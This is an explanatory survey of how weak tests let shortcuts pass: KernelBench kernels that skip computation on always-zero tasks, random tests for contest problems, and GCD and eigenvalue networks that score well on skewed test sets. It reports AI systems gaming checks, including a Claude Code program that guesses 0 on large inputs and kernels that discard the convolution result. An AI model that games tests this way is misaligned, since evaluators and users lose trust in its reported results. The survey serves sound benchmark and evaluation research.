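The last steps of problems 80 and 83 don't change the result, since GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) maps zero to zero and dropout leaves zeros unchanged. The program takes between 0.011 and 0.022 milliseconds in all three cases, so the speedups mostly reflect how long the reference took.

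Zhang and colleagues write that the output of Problem 23 is zero regardless of the weights, but it generally wouldn't be if GroupNorm's scales and shifts were trained. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, GroupNorm multiplies each channel by a scale and adds a shift. A network normally learns both in training, but KernelBench leaves them at their starting values of 1 and 0.

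Changing the test inputs cannot expose these programs, because zero is the correct output for every finite input. GPT-5.5's corrected average speedup on Level 2 is 0.85× without the three tasks. Including them would raise it to about 0.98×, close to parity with PyTorch.

Earlier systems also benefited from these tasks. Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, lists a kernel on its public leaderboard that runs a version of problem 23 in 0.01 milliseconds, a speedup of 128.51×. The convolution takes about 2 billion multiplications, so finishing it in that time would require about 200 trillion per second, a rate that only specialized matrix circuits could approach. The kernel very probably skips the convolution.

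Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, reported a peak speedup of 120× for a model they had trained by reinforcement learning. They tested each program on 1,000 random inputs because they had found the usual five insufficient. *CudaForge* (2025), a paper on a competing system, reports that the 120× speedup came from problem 83. More random inputs would not have made the test for that problem any stricter, because its output hardly depends on the input.

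*CudaForge* also prints the record program, but the printed code carries out all five steps in PyTorch, so it could hardly be 120 times faster than the reference, which carries out the same steps. The printed code also stores the convolution's stride and padding, with a comment that they are for calculating the output's shape, but never uses them. A program that returned zeros would need those values to create an array of the right size. The most likely explanation is that the record program did return zeros and that the printed code is not the version Li and colleagues timed.

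Other tasks have a constant output that isn't zero. METR gives *mean(softmax(x))* as an example of a task that simplifies to a constant. The outputs of a softmax over K entries add up to 1, so their mean is 1/K for any input x. Zhu and colleagues list this task with *relu(x−2)* as insensitive to uniform random inputs. Including numbers above 2 in the test inputs would fix *relu(x−2)*, which is always zero on numbers from 0 to 1, but *mean(softmax(x))* is constant on every input, so the task itself has to be changed.

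Softmax over a single number is always 1, because softmax outputs sum to 1. One Level 2 task averages the output of a convolution over its channels, which leaves one number at each position, and then applies softmax over that channel dimension. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a kernel for this task that recorded a speedup of 123.6×. The source code contains the whole convolution, in nested loops, but never uses the result and instead writes a value computed from 1.0. Compilers delete calculations with unused results, which probably explains the speed. A reader who skimmed the code could easily conclude that its output came from the convolution.

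### Shortcuts that still need the input

A reduction rewrites a task as a much smaller one with the same answer, and the smaller task may still depend on the input. Problem 18 multiplies the input by a matrix and adds up each row of the result. Summing the matrix's weights before multiplying gives the same total with far fewer multiplications. The later steps, such as taking a maximum or an average, change nothing because they act on a single number.

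Problem 44 contains a transposed convolution, which multiplies every input number by every weight in a filter and spreads the products over a larger output. The task then averages that output, and taking the average a second time changes nothing. If no products fall outside the output, their total is the sum of the inputs times the sum of the weights, so a program can compute the average without building that output.

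Top models had speedups above 10× on problems 18, 42 and 44. Zhang and colleagues kept these tasks because the programs still do some real computation on the data. That is reasonable, although dependence on the input doesn't guarantee a meaningful test. In the original release of KernelBench, Lange and colleagues found that problem 44's output stayed within 0.01 of zero, so a check with a generous absolute tolerance would accept zero as the answer.

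Such rewriting is also easy to get slightly wrong. Padding in a transposed convolution trims the edges of the output, so a program that multiplies the two sums without correcting for this will produce a small error. The eight kernels that only Claude flagged in the audit contain faulty simplifications of transposed convolutions. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the faults, but the kernels may ignore the trimmed edges. On a large output, the trimmed part contributes little, so the error could stay within tolerance.

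Gemini 3 Flash's kernel for NetVLAD, a network that condenses many image features into one long vector, relies on an identity with an exception. The network joins K = 32 vectors of 512 numbers, each scaled to length 1, and divides the result by its length. By Pythagoras, the joined vector has length

√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √K = √32 ≈ 5.66

so the kernel multiplies by 1/√K and never measures the length. If one of the vectors is zero, scaling can't give it length 1, and the correct length is √31.

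Even if the random inputs had produced a zero vector, the test would most likely have missed the error. The output entries are typically about 0.008, and dividing by √32 instead of the correct √31 changes them by 1.6%, or about 0.0001, which is a tenth of the absolute tolerance. The shortcut also gained little speed, since the kernel was only 1.1 times as fast as the reference.

The NetVLAD kernel is more of a hack than the running product. Both rely on assumptions about the data, but the NetVLAD kernel cannot detect when its assumption fails.

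### Removing tasks or repairing them

METR's review of KernelBench removed 45 of the 250 tasks in Levels 1 to 3. (The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab puts the number at 43, without explaining the difference.) METR filtered out tasks whose outputs:

- all lay between −0.01 and 0.01
- varied too little from one random seed to another
- were too uniform along one of the array's dimensions.

METR justifies the first filter by noting that rounding errors can swamp such small values. A simpler justification is that METR's tolerance was also 0.01, so a program that returned only zeros would have passed every task this filter removed. The second filter targets programs that store an old output and return it for new inputs. METR kept some tasks by varying the network's weights as well as the inputs, and conceded that many of the removed tasks could probably be fixed with better weights or test inputs.

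Lange and colleagues built on these filters. They set a threshold of 0.01 for how much the output must vary, and they used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to find tasks whose reference code was inefficient or did redundant work. Their system's average speedup on Levels 1 and 2 fell from 3.13× to 1.49× once they excluded the tasks that failed these checks.

Constant outputs explain only part of that drop. The researchers excluded nearly 90 of the 200 tasks, and more than two-thirds of these failed only because Claude judged the reference inefficient. One was a GELU task, which PyTorch runs as seven separate kernels. Zhang and colleagues present a kernel that fuses those seven steps, for a speedup of 8.5×, as a model of genuine optimization. Surprisingly, Lange and colleagues' results show that problem 83, whose output is always zero, passed every statistical filter and failed only Claude's review.

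In version 0.1 of KernelBench, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the benchmark, repaired flawed tasks where it could and replaced only those it couldn't fix. It removed a softmax that produced only ones because it came after an overall average, and it changed chains in which a later step undid an earlier one or a second normalization had no effect. It kept some tasks that METR had criticized for reducing large arrays to a few numbers or including redundant steps, if real networks do the same or the task tests a difficult edge case. An image classifier, for example, turns many numbers into a few scores. Removing all such tasks would make the benchmark cleaner but less like the code that people want to speed up.

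The lab wrote that every task should now produce outputs that vary with the input, but it missed at least three tasks, whose outputs are always zero. The same revision may have made averages easier to fake, because it enlarged many Level 1 and Level 2 inputs to get more reliable timings. In the original release, Lange and colleagues flagged four loss functions for varying too little, but not the hinge loss. At the size Zhang and colleagues used, the hinge loss varies by only about 0.0028 between seeds, well below the threshold of 0.01.

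Zhang and colleagues found the always-zero tasks with an automatic detector. For each of the 250 tasks, it runs the reference with three random seeds on each of the four versions of the input, and it flags a task only if the output is the same for all three seeds in every version. On the original inputs alone, the detector flagged many more tasks, mostly deep Level 3 networks whose untrained outputs are so small that rounding noise dominates them. The outputs of these additional tasks all varied in at least one rescaled version, which left only problems 23, 80 and 83 flagged.

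An output that stays constant in all four versions is good evidence of an algebraic identity, but not proof. A task such as *relu(x−5)* would also return zero in every version, because even tripled inputs never exceed 3, so the researchers' short derivations for the three tasks matter. The detector also misses tasks whose outputs vary by less than the tolerance. It did not flag KernelBench's softmax task, although a program that returns zeros could pass if the softmax is wide enough. Comparing the variation with the tolerance would reveal such tasks.

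### Cheating or skill

Papers can disagree about whether the same simplification is an achievement or a loophole. A Level 1 task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The reference builds the full diagonal matrix and multiplies in the usual way. But multiplying each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry gives the same result, and for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns it takes 4,096 times fewer multiplications.

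Li and colleagues use this simplification, with a speedup of 64×, to showcase their system. Lange and colleagues print a kernel that uses it, with a speedup of 51×, as an example of exploiting a compromised task, and they count removing redundant operations as cheating. *CudaForge* objects that Li and colleagues' solution is a single line of PyTorch with no custom kernel. The same is true of nine of their ten fastest programs.

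The instructions support Li and colleagues' position. KernelBench's prompt, which *CudaForge* reprints, invites "algorithmic changes" and includes the line "You are only limited by your imagination." Zhang and colleagues also instructed their AI judges to accept algebraic simplification if the result is mathematically equivalent. A model that follows such a prompt and returns the right answer for every input has broken no rule. Optimizing compilers also remove redundant work, and people don't consider that cheating.

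Zhang and colleagues argue that a 235× speedup on an always-zero task shows that a model can analyze the specification, but that leaderboard readers will take it for skill at writing kernels. They blame the task rather than the model, so they removed the three tasks for everyone instead of marking GPT-5.5's answers wrong. This remedy is fairer, and it doesn't require guessing what a model intended. It also keeps the diagonal-matrix task, where a model earns credit for noticing something a good programmer would also notice.

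An array of zeros would be a more useful response to KernelBench's problem 83 if it came with a note that the chain of layers always outputs zero. In a real network, that is almost certainly a bug, and a programmer who found it would be expected to report it. KernelBench gives no credit for such a note, since it records only whether the output matches and how long the program took.

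## Random tests for programming-contest problems

KernelBench allows small numerical errors, and many shortcuts pass because their errors are small enough. Most programming-contest problems require an exact answer, such as a whole number or "yes" or "no", so a program can't pass by being close. Random tests still let wrong programs pass, because they almost never include the inputs on which those programs fail.

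A contest problem describes a task, sets limits on the input (say, a string of up to 100,000 letters) and gives a few examples. The contest's server, called the judge, runs each submitted program on hidden tests and accepts it only if every answer is right and arrives within a time limit, often about two seconds. Researchers use the same problems to evaluate code-writing models and to train them by reinforcement learning.

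Contest sites publish their problems but rarely their tests, so researchers have to generate their own (Wang, Liu and colleagues, *CodeContests+*, 2025). Random inputs are the easiest to produce. A short script draws values within the problem's limits, and an accepted solution supplies the answers. Asking a language model for inputs doesn't necessarily help, since simple prompts tend to produce "random and overly simple inputs" (*rStar-Coder*, 2025).

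### Balanced brackets

A string of brackets is balanced if each opening bracket can be paired with a later closing bracket, with no brackets left over. The string `(()())` is balanced and `)(` is not. A correct program reads from left to right, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. It answers "yes" if the total never drops below zero and ends at zero.

The number of balanced strings with m pairs of brackets is a Catalan number:

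balanced strings = (number of ways to place m opening brackets in 2m positions) / (m + 1)

For strings of length 40, m is 20 and the formula gives 6,564,120,420 balanced strings, or 0.6% of the 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible strings. A program that always answers "no" is right on the other 99.4% and passes all of twenty uniformly random tests about 89% of the time.

A program that answers "yes" whenever the string has twenty brackets of each kind, in any order, checks part of what makes a string balanced. But about 12.5% of random strings have equal counts, and only one in 21 of those is balanced, so the program is wrong on 11.9% of random strings. It passes twenty random tests only about 8% of the time, which ranks it well below a program that never reads its input.

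Longer random strings are even less likely to be balanced. At length 1,000, only about one in 20,000 is, so a program that always answers "no" passes twenty tests 99.9% of the time. Many contest problems put several cases in one input file, which helps if the cases are short. A file of 5,000 strings of length 40 would contain about 30 balanced ones, while a file of the same size with two strings of length 100,000 would almost certainly contain none.

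The obvious fix is to make ten of the twenty strings balanced. The program that always answers "no" then fails, but the counting program is tested on only ten unbalanced strings and now passes 28% of the time. To catch it reliably, the tester needs to include strings with equal counts in the wrong order, which requires anticipating that particular mistake.

### Inputs that make a program slow

Random tests can also miss programs that are correct but too slow. Quicksort sorts a list by choosing one element, the pivot, splitting the rest into smaller and larger elements, and sorting each part the same way. If a program always uses the first element as the pivot, then on a random list of 100,000 different numbers the splits are usually uneven but good enough, and it makes about 2 million comparisons. On a list that is already sorted, every split leaves one side empty, and the program makes about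 5 billion comparisons. A random list of that length will never be sorted in practice, so adding more random tests won't expose the problem.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with trees, which are networks that branch out from a root. The task is to add up the distances from every node to the root, and the slow program walks each path separately. If a generator attaches each new node to a random earlier one, the paths are short, and 100,000 nodes take a little over a million steps. A tree that forms a single chain takes 5 billion steps. If the generator instead makes every labeled tree equally likely, the paths are longer than in the first case and the program takes about 40 million steps, which is still fast enough to pass.

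Inputs of this kind are hard for language models to write. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), tests written by GPT-4.1 exposed 42% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 21% of those that exceeded the time limit.

### AlphaCode's false positives

The best-known early measurements come from *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes DeepMind's contest-solving system and its CodeContests dataset. The researchers took 50 problems that a small version of their model had apparently solved and read one passing program for each. When the programs had to pass only the tests collected from the web, 62% of them were wrong. The same check found 60% on an older dataset, APPS, and 30% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

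These figures give the share of passing programs that are wrong, so they don't show how likely a wrong program is to pass. The model also had up to a million attempts at each CodeContests problem, which made it likely to find a wrong program that passed if the tests allowed one.

To improve the tests, the researchers made small random changes to existing inputs, such as raising a number by one or swapping two characters. They kept a changed input if 30 correct programs all gave the same output. They also dropped evaluation problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same answer, so that a constant "yes" or "no" could not pass. The false-positive rate fell to 4%, but that is two of 50 programs, so the true rate could easily be above 10%.

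A larger share of the passing programs, another 42%, were correct but too slow for a real contest. He et al. give this share as 46%, but their figure includes the wrong programs. The way the tests were generated probably explains much of this. Codeforces, the contest site that supplied most of the tests, shows only part of any test longer than about 400 characters, and small changes to a short input leave it short.

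Requiring two different answers rules out a program that always prints the same one, but not a program that solves small inputs and guesses on large ones. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reproduces such a program by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It counts arrangements by brute force for n up to 3 and prints 0 for anything larger, with a code comment that most large test cases probably have the answer 0. The researchers withheld up to ten tests per problem from the agents, but in three cases Claude Code's partial solutions passed those too, which the researchers attribute to a poor distribution of test cases. Withholding tests stops a program from memorizing answers, but a guess that works on the visible tests will also work on hidden tests from the same distribution.

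### Generators that aim at mistakes

He and colleagues had GPT-4o write several kinds of input for each problem in a dataset called HardTests:

- ten small inputs, written directly by the model
- random inputs from a generator program or, if the answer falls into categories such as "yes" and "no", a separate generator for each category
- "hacking" inputs, for which the model first describes some flawed solutions and then writes generators to break them.

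The evaluation covered 1,253 problems, with ten programs per problem from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. Official tests or the contest site's verdicts determined which programs were correct. With only the directly written inputs, 42% of the passing programs were correct. Adding the random and category-based inputs raised this to 65%, and adding the hacking inputs raised it to 79%. At each stage, the tests accepted about 92% of the correct programs. Of the programs that passed CodeContests' tests, 52% were correct, compared with 61% for TACO, another dataset.

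HardTests largely lost its advantage on programs written by human contestants. Of the programs that passed its tests, 79% were correct, compared with 81% for TACO and 78% for CodeContests. He et al. suggest that models more often write programs that give the right answers but run slowly, which large inputs catch. Running out of time accounted for 30% of the models' failures but only 15% of the humans'.

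In Wang and colleagues' method, an AI agent writes a generator program with adjustable settings, such as input size or a special structure, and about 20 commands that cover small, large and awkward cases. *AutoCode* (2025) adds every possible small input for suitable problems, and inputs designed to maximize the work of particular algorithms.

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting an agent read an incorrect program before trying to make it fail. Some contest programs compare long strings by reducing each to a short number called a hash. Such a program fails only when two different strings have the same hash, which rarely happens with random strings. The agent constructs such pairs, and it broke every program on which it tried this.

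Across 2,000 problems, the tests that Shi and colleagues added to CodeContests+ raised the share of wrong programs it rejects from about 85% to 96%, and barely changed the share of correct programs it accepts. The agent wrote its tests against specific wrong programs that the old tests had accepted, so the gain may be smaller on new programs. Five models' scores fell modestly, by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points, but GPT-5-Mini moved ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, which had led by 0.2 points.

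A more direct comparison with random testing comes from Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*. They gave five coding agents the problem statement and one correct solution, but none of the programs to be tested, and allowed up to 50 inputs per problem. On 26,682 programs that the Japanese contest site AtCoder had rejected, the agents' tests caught 92% to 93%, close to the official tests' 94%. The same number of random inputs caught about 83%. (These figures give no credit for catching slow programs.)

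On a separate collection of faulty programs, the first random input caught about twice as many as the first agent-written one, but later random inputs were largely redundant, each adding only about a sixth as much.

Official tests also miss bugs. Among 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted, one agent's tests exposed bugs in 589 (2.9%), and the five agents' tests together exposed bugs in 906. Studies that treat the official verdict as correct therefore count some good tests as mistakes.

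### Inputs that break the rules

The main objection to generated tests is that a harder input may also be invalid. Wang and colleagues use the example of topological sorting, which orders the nodes of a network so that every arrow points from an earlier node to a later one. Valid inputs for this problem contain no loops. If a generator creates a loop, no right answer exists, and a correct program may crash or print meaningless output.

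Wang and colleagues checked the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests and found that only 67% had valid inputs, even though 30 correct programs had agreed on each answer. They then ran 1.72 million human submissions on 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of these problems, CodeContests' tests rejected at least 90% of the wrong programs but also at least 90% of the correct ones. The two causes were invalid inputs and the many problems with several right answers, for which CodeContests accepted only one.

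*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes the trade-off on individual problems. On one problem, new tests cut false positives from 20.3% to 3.0%, but the share of correct programs that passed fell from 100% to 80.5%. The researchers accepted this loss because the problem had many subtleties that the original tests missed. On another problem, the new inputs were so large that most correct programs ran out of time, and on two others the new inputs broke the input rules. A drop in accepted programs can mean that the tests are wrong or that many supposedly correct programs share a bug, and the pass rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

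The usual way to catch invalid inputs is a validator, a program that checks each input against every rule in the problem statement. In Wang and colleagues' system, one agent writes the validator, and another writes the generator and must revise it until all the generated inputs pass. The validator must accept the examples in the problem statement, which catches some validators that are too strict, but the system has no automatic check for validators that omit a rule.

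Shi and colleagues test for both faults with an agent that gives the validator illegal inputs designed to get past it, as well as unusual legal ones. The agent repairs the validator after each failure. This approach doesn't work for some rules. For example, if a problem guarantees that a network contains a route through every node exactly once, checking the guarantee may be harder than solving the problem. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases.

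Validators can change results a great deal. Xie and colleagues discarded 1,094 apparently buggy programs because they had failed only on illegal inputs, and kept 906. Illegal inputs can also make weak tests look strong, because wrong programs fail on them along with correct ones. When Shi and colleagues removed the last few illegal inputs from CodeContests+, the share of wrong programs it rejected fell from 82.2% to 82.1%.

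*VeriContest* (2026) replaces the check with a proof. A model writes each generator and a formal proof that every input it produces is legal, and a program called Verus verifies the proof. This removes the risk of a buggy validator, but someone still has to translate the problem's rules into formal language correctly.

### What better tests did for trained models

*CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several test sets on about 11 million human submissions, then used each set to train the same 7-billion-parameter model. To build the paper's own set, GPT-5 writes a test generator, receives feedback on which correct programs the tests reject and which wrong ones they accept, and revises the generator up to three times. The last column gives the trained model's score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. The model scored 25.1% before this training.

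| Test set | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2% | 81.5% | 27.1% |
| CodeContests+, smallest version | 85.7% | 86.0% | 26.5% |
| CodeContests+, largest version | 83.8% | 89.4% | 29.6% |
| HardTests | 68.1% | 89.2% | 26.5% |
| CodeContests-O | 89.4% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

CodeContests-O has about 40 tests per problem, compared with 97 in the largest version of CodeContests+, so its lead doesn't come from having more tests. The results in its first two columns, but not its training scores, are somewhat inflated because GPT-5 revised the generators using programs from the same pool later used to evaluate them.

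The 68.1% figure for HardTests is far below the 92% or more that He and colleagues measured. Shi and colleagues found 98% on problems with a single right answer and 87% on the rest, after removing illegal inputs and improving the programs that judge the answers. Differences in how the groups handled multiple right answers may therefore explain part of the gap.

Other groups found smaller gains. Wang et al. trained a 32-billion-parameter model, and replacing CodeContests' tests with their own raised the model's score on medium problems from 78.6% to 81.2% and its scores on easy and hard problems by about one point. He et al. trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with HardTests. Its success rate on a single attempt, initially 38.5%, fell to 37.0% with TACO and rose to 39.4% with HardTests. With ten attempts per problem, the HardTests model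 solved 65% of the benchmark's 105 problems and the TACO model solved 57%, a difference of only eight problems.

In most of these comparisons, the better tests both rejected more wrong programs and accepted more correct ones, so it is hard to tell which change helped. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, HardTests and the largest version of CodeContests+ reject wrong programs at nearly the same rate, but HardTests accepts fewer correct ones, and training with it produced the weaker model. This suggests that rejecting correct programs harms training, though the evidence is only one pair of training runs.

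*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training on tests that accept wrong programs. It cites an audit of two public training benchmarks in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks accepted at least one wrong program, and compares training on such tests with training on repaired ones. Models improved under both. The amount of reward that went to wrong programs stayed flat during training, so in this experiment, at least, the model did not increasingly learn to exploit the faulty tests.

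## Greatest common divisors of uniformly drawn integers

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two random whole numbers, the largest number that divides both, is usually 1 and rarely more than 10. A program that always answers 1 is therefore usually right, just as a program that always answers "no" does well on random bracket strings because almost none of them are balanced. In a 2023 experiment, small neural networks scored up to 97% on uniformly drawn pairs while getting most of the GCDs from 1 to 100 wrong.

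### How often each answer comes up

Suppose a test draws two integers uniformly from 1 to 1,000,000. A prime p divides a random integer with probability 1/p, so it divides both with probability 1/p². The GCD is 1 if no prime divides both, and multiplying 1 − 1/p² over all primes gives 6/π², or about 0.608. For the GCD to be k, both numbers must be multiples of k, which has probability 1/k², and dividing them by k must leave two numbers whose GCD is 1. Together these give

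P(GCD = k) = 6/(π²k²)

The formula is exact only for an unlimited range, but the error is negligible for a range of a million. A program that always answers 1 is therefore right about 61% of the time. The GCD is 2 for 15.2% of pairs and 3 for 6.8%. Only 5.8% of pairs have a GCD above 10, and about one pair in 15,000 has a GCD of 97.

### Reading divisibility off the last digits

In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to output the GCD of such pairs. The networks were trained only on this task, so their mistakes don't indicate what large language models can do. Each network received the two numbers as sequences of digits, and Charton varied the base.

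The base mattered a great deal, because it determines which divisors can be read from a number's last digits. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, and the last two digits show whether it is divisible by 4 or 25, but the last digits don't show whether it is divisible by 3 or 7. In base 2, the number of zeros at the end gives the largest power of 2 that divides the number. For example, 8 is 1000 in base 2 and 12 is 1100. The shorter run of zeros has length two, so the largest power of 2 that divides both is 2², or 4, which is also their GCD.

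By comparing inputs with outputs, Charton found that each network had learned a list of divisors and returned the largest one that divided both numbers. In base 10, the list contained the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25. For a pair with a GCD of 15, the base-10 network returned 5 and the base-2 network returned 1. About 99.9% of pairs with the same GCD got the same result, whether or not it was correct.

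This is a partial method, and it has nothing to do with Euclid's algorithm, the standard procedure of repeated division with remainder.

### The score the rule should get

If a network recognizes every product of the base's prime factors, its answer is right exactly when the GCD has no other prime factors. Its expected score is the sum of 6/(π²k²) over all such k. Every whole number has only one prime factorization, so the sum splits into a product with one factor for each prime p that divides the base:

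1 + 1/p² + 1/p⁴ + … = p²/(p² − 1)

score = (6/π²) × the product of p²/(p² − 1) over the primes dividing the base

For base 2, the score is 0.608 × 4/3, or 81.1%. Base 10 adds the prime 5, whose factor of 25/24 raises the score to 84.4%. Base 420, which is 2² × 3 × 5 × 7, also adds the primes 3 and 7, whose factors of 9/8 and 49/48 raise it to 97.0%.

| Base | Prime factors | Predicted score | Measured score | Correct GCDs from 1 to 100 |
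|---|---|---|---|---|
| 997 | 997 | 60.8% | 61.3% | 1 |
| 15 | 3, 5 | 71.2% | 71.7% | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 81.1% | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.4% | 84.7% | 13 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 95.0% | 94.7% | 27 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 97.0% | 96.8% | 38 |

The measured scores are close to the predictions. Most are slightly higher, probably because Charton reports the best of six experiments for each base. For base 420, the network had not learned to recognize 27, 32 or 49, and accounting for that lowers the prediction to 96.7%.

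Charton's appendix makes the rule look less accurate than it is because it combines the primes with a formula that is wrong for any base with more than one prime factor. The formula predicts 88.6% for base 10 and 80.3% for base 15, and the base 15 prediction is almost nine points above the measured score.

The base-997 network learned only to answer 1, and it still scored 61.3%. Making the networks larger didn't help. In base 30, networks with 300,000 and 714 million parameters both scored about 93%.

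### A test with equal numbers of every answer

The last column of the table comes from a second test set of 100,000 pairs, which Charton stratified by GCD. To make each pair, the generator picks k uniformly from 1 to 100, draws pairs of numbers up to 1,000,000/k until the two have a GCD of 1, and multiplies both by k. Each GCD from 1 to 100 then appears about 1,000 times, so a program that always answers 1 scores 1%.

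On this set the base-420 network gets 38 of the 100 GCDs right. Someone who saw only the 96.8% would assume that the network made only occasional mistakes. The two measures can also rank networks differently. The base-15 network gets more GCDs right than the base-2 network but scores ten points lower on uniform pairs, because it can't recognize even numbers.

Further progress also barely raises the score on uniform pairs. If the base-420 network learned to recognize 11, its score would rise by less than a point. Learning 97 would add about 0.01 points, which is smaller than the sampling error of a test with 100,000 pairs, since only six or seven of those pairs have a GCD of 97.

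The right test set depends on the purpose. Uniform pairs would be a fair test for someone who needed the GCDs of arbitrary large numbers. But people mostly compute GCDs to reduce fractions, and when a fraction needs reducing, its numerator and denominator have a GCD above 1. Charton also trained networks to reduce fractions whose numerator and denominator shared a large random factor, and they got at most 0.21% right. That task also requires division, which the networks did badly, so the GCD was not the only obstacle.

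### Training on small numbers and rare answers

Uniform sampling affects training as well as testing. Nine-tenths of the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 are above 100,000, so a network almost never trains on a pair like 6 and 9. Charton therefore tried drawing the two input numbers from a log-uniform distribution. The generator draws x uniformly from 0 to the logarithm of a million and rounds eˣ to a whole number, which makes one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones. Both numbers are below 100 in 11% of the resulting training pairs. Charton left the test pairs unchanged.

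Log-uniform operands raised the number of correct GCDs from 13 to 48 in base 10. The best result was 73, in base 2401. The base-2401 network scored 99.1% on uniform pairs but got 27 of the 100 GCDs wrong. It had learned no prime above 23, so it output 1 whenever the GCD was one of the 16 primes from 29 to 97.

Charton then made the GCDs in the training data log-uniform as well, so that a GCD of k had a probability proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². The share of pairs with a GCD of 1 fell from 61% to 19%, and a GCD of 97 became about 30 times as common. In all the bases from 1,000 up, networks trained with both changes got 87 to 91 GCDs right.

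| Training pairs | Base 10, uniform test | Base 10, correct GCDs | Base 1000, uniform test | Base 1000, correct GCDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 84.7% | 13 | 84.7% | 14 |
| Log-uniform operands | 97.6% | 48 | 99.1% | 71 |
| Log-uniform operands and outcomes | 94.3% | 65 | 97.9% | 91 |

The second change improved the networks' coverage but lowered their score on uniform pairs, so a leaderboard based on uniform pairs would have given a higher rank to the networks that had learned fewer GCDs.

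### Why full balance had a cost

When Charton made every GCD from 1 to 100 equally common in training, in base 10, the score on uniform pairs became erratic. It was 81% after 266 rounds of training, 6% after 267 and 4% after 268.

The network still grouped pairs by the divisors it could recognize. But it couldn't tell apart GCDs such as 1, 3, 7 and 19, because none of them is divisible by 2 or 5, so it gave the same answer for all of them. With the natural distribution, 1 is by far the most common GCD in this group, so the network answers 1 and is right for most of the pairs. With balanced training, all GCDs in the group are equally common, so no answer is better than another, and the network's answer changed from 1 to 19 to 73 in successive rounds. Whenever the answer was not 1, the network was wrong on the 61% of uniform pairs whose GCD is 1, while the number of GCDs it predicted correctly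 hardly changed.

With longer training in base 1000, the network got 95 GCDs right when trained on balanced outcomes, more than when trained on log-uniform ones. But it did worst on the most common GCDs, answering correctly for only 43% of pairs with a GCD of 1, 74% of those with a GCD of 2 and 85% of those with a GCD of 3. Even with no other mistakes, it would have scored about 60% on uniform pairs, no better than always answering 1.

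Balancing a small part of the training data sped up learning, at least in small bases. In base 30, replacing 5% of the training data with pairs whose GCDs were uniformly distributed cut the time to learn 27 GCDs from 660 rounds to 175.

### Random matrices with predictable eigenvalues

The GCD task has one very common answer. In other tasks, the answers all differ but follow a predictable pattern. A symmetric matrix is a square table of numbers that stays the same when its rows and columns are swapped. Multiplying certain vectors by the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips them, and these scaling factors are its eigenvalues. An n × n symmetric matrix has n eigenvalues.

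If the entries are independent random numbers with a mean of zero, Wigner's semicircle law describes the eigenvalues of a large matrix. Their histogram approaches the shape

p(λ) = √(4σ² − λ²) / (2πσ²), for λ between −2σ and 2σ

With entries drawn uniformly from −10 to 10, σ is 10√(n/3). For a matrix with 1,000 rows, σ is about 183 and the eigenvalues run from about −365 to 365. A program could list 1,000 values spaced according to the semicircle without reading the matrix. By a rough estimate, its total error would be less than 1% of the eigenvalues' total size, so it would pass at a tolerance of 2%.

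Charton (2021), in *Linear algebra with transformers*, trained networks on such random matrices, but mostly on small ones with five to 20 rows. A fixed list of eigenvalues would be far off for a 5 × 5 matrix, so a network has to use the matrix's entries. The networks did so, and their predictions were within 2% of the correct eigenvalues almost every time on new 5 × 5 matrices from the same distribution.

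Charton built matrices with other eigenvalue distributions to find out what the networks had learned. The generator takes a random symmetric matrix, keeps its eigenvectors (the vectors it only stretches), replaces its eigenvalues with draws from a chosen distribution and rebuilds the matrix. The network trained on ordinary random matrices got 26% right when the eigenvalues followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. It got 25% right for a normal distribution, 19% for a uniform one and none when all the eigenvalues were positive. Matrices with no negative eigenvalues are common in practice, since every covariance matrix is one.

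The network's accuracy fell to 7% when Charton changed only the scale of the test matrices, making their entries 1.2 times as large on average. Doubling every entry of a matrix doubles every eigenvalue, so a method that really computes eigenvalues works at any scale.

A network trained on matrices with Laplace-distributed eigenvalues did far better, scoring at least 94% on every test distribution and 99% on the ordinary random matrices. A follow-up, *What is my math transformer doing?* (Charton, 2022), compared seven training distributions. On 8 × 8 matrices, a network trained on 36 million ordinary examples got almost no answers right, even when tested on ordinary matrices. A network trained on the same number of Laplace examples scored 100% on that test. Matching the training data to the test data was therefore far from the best choice.

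Charton suspected that long tails help because they supply more extreme cases. The follow-up tested this on matrix inversion, where the extreme cases are matrices whose largest and smallest eigenvalues differ greatly. Uniformly distributed eigenvalues produced the fewest such matrices, but networks trained on them did about as well as networks trained on other distributions, so Charton dropped the explanation.

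### Work from 2025 and 2026

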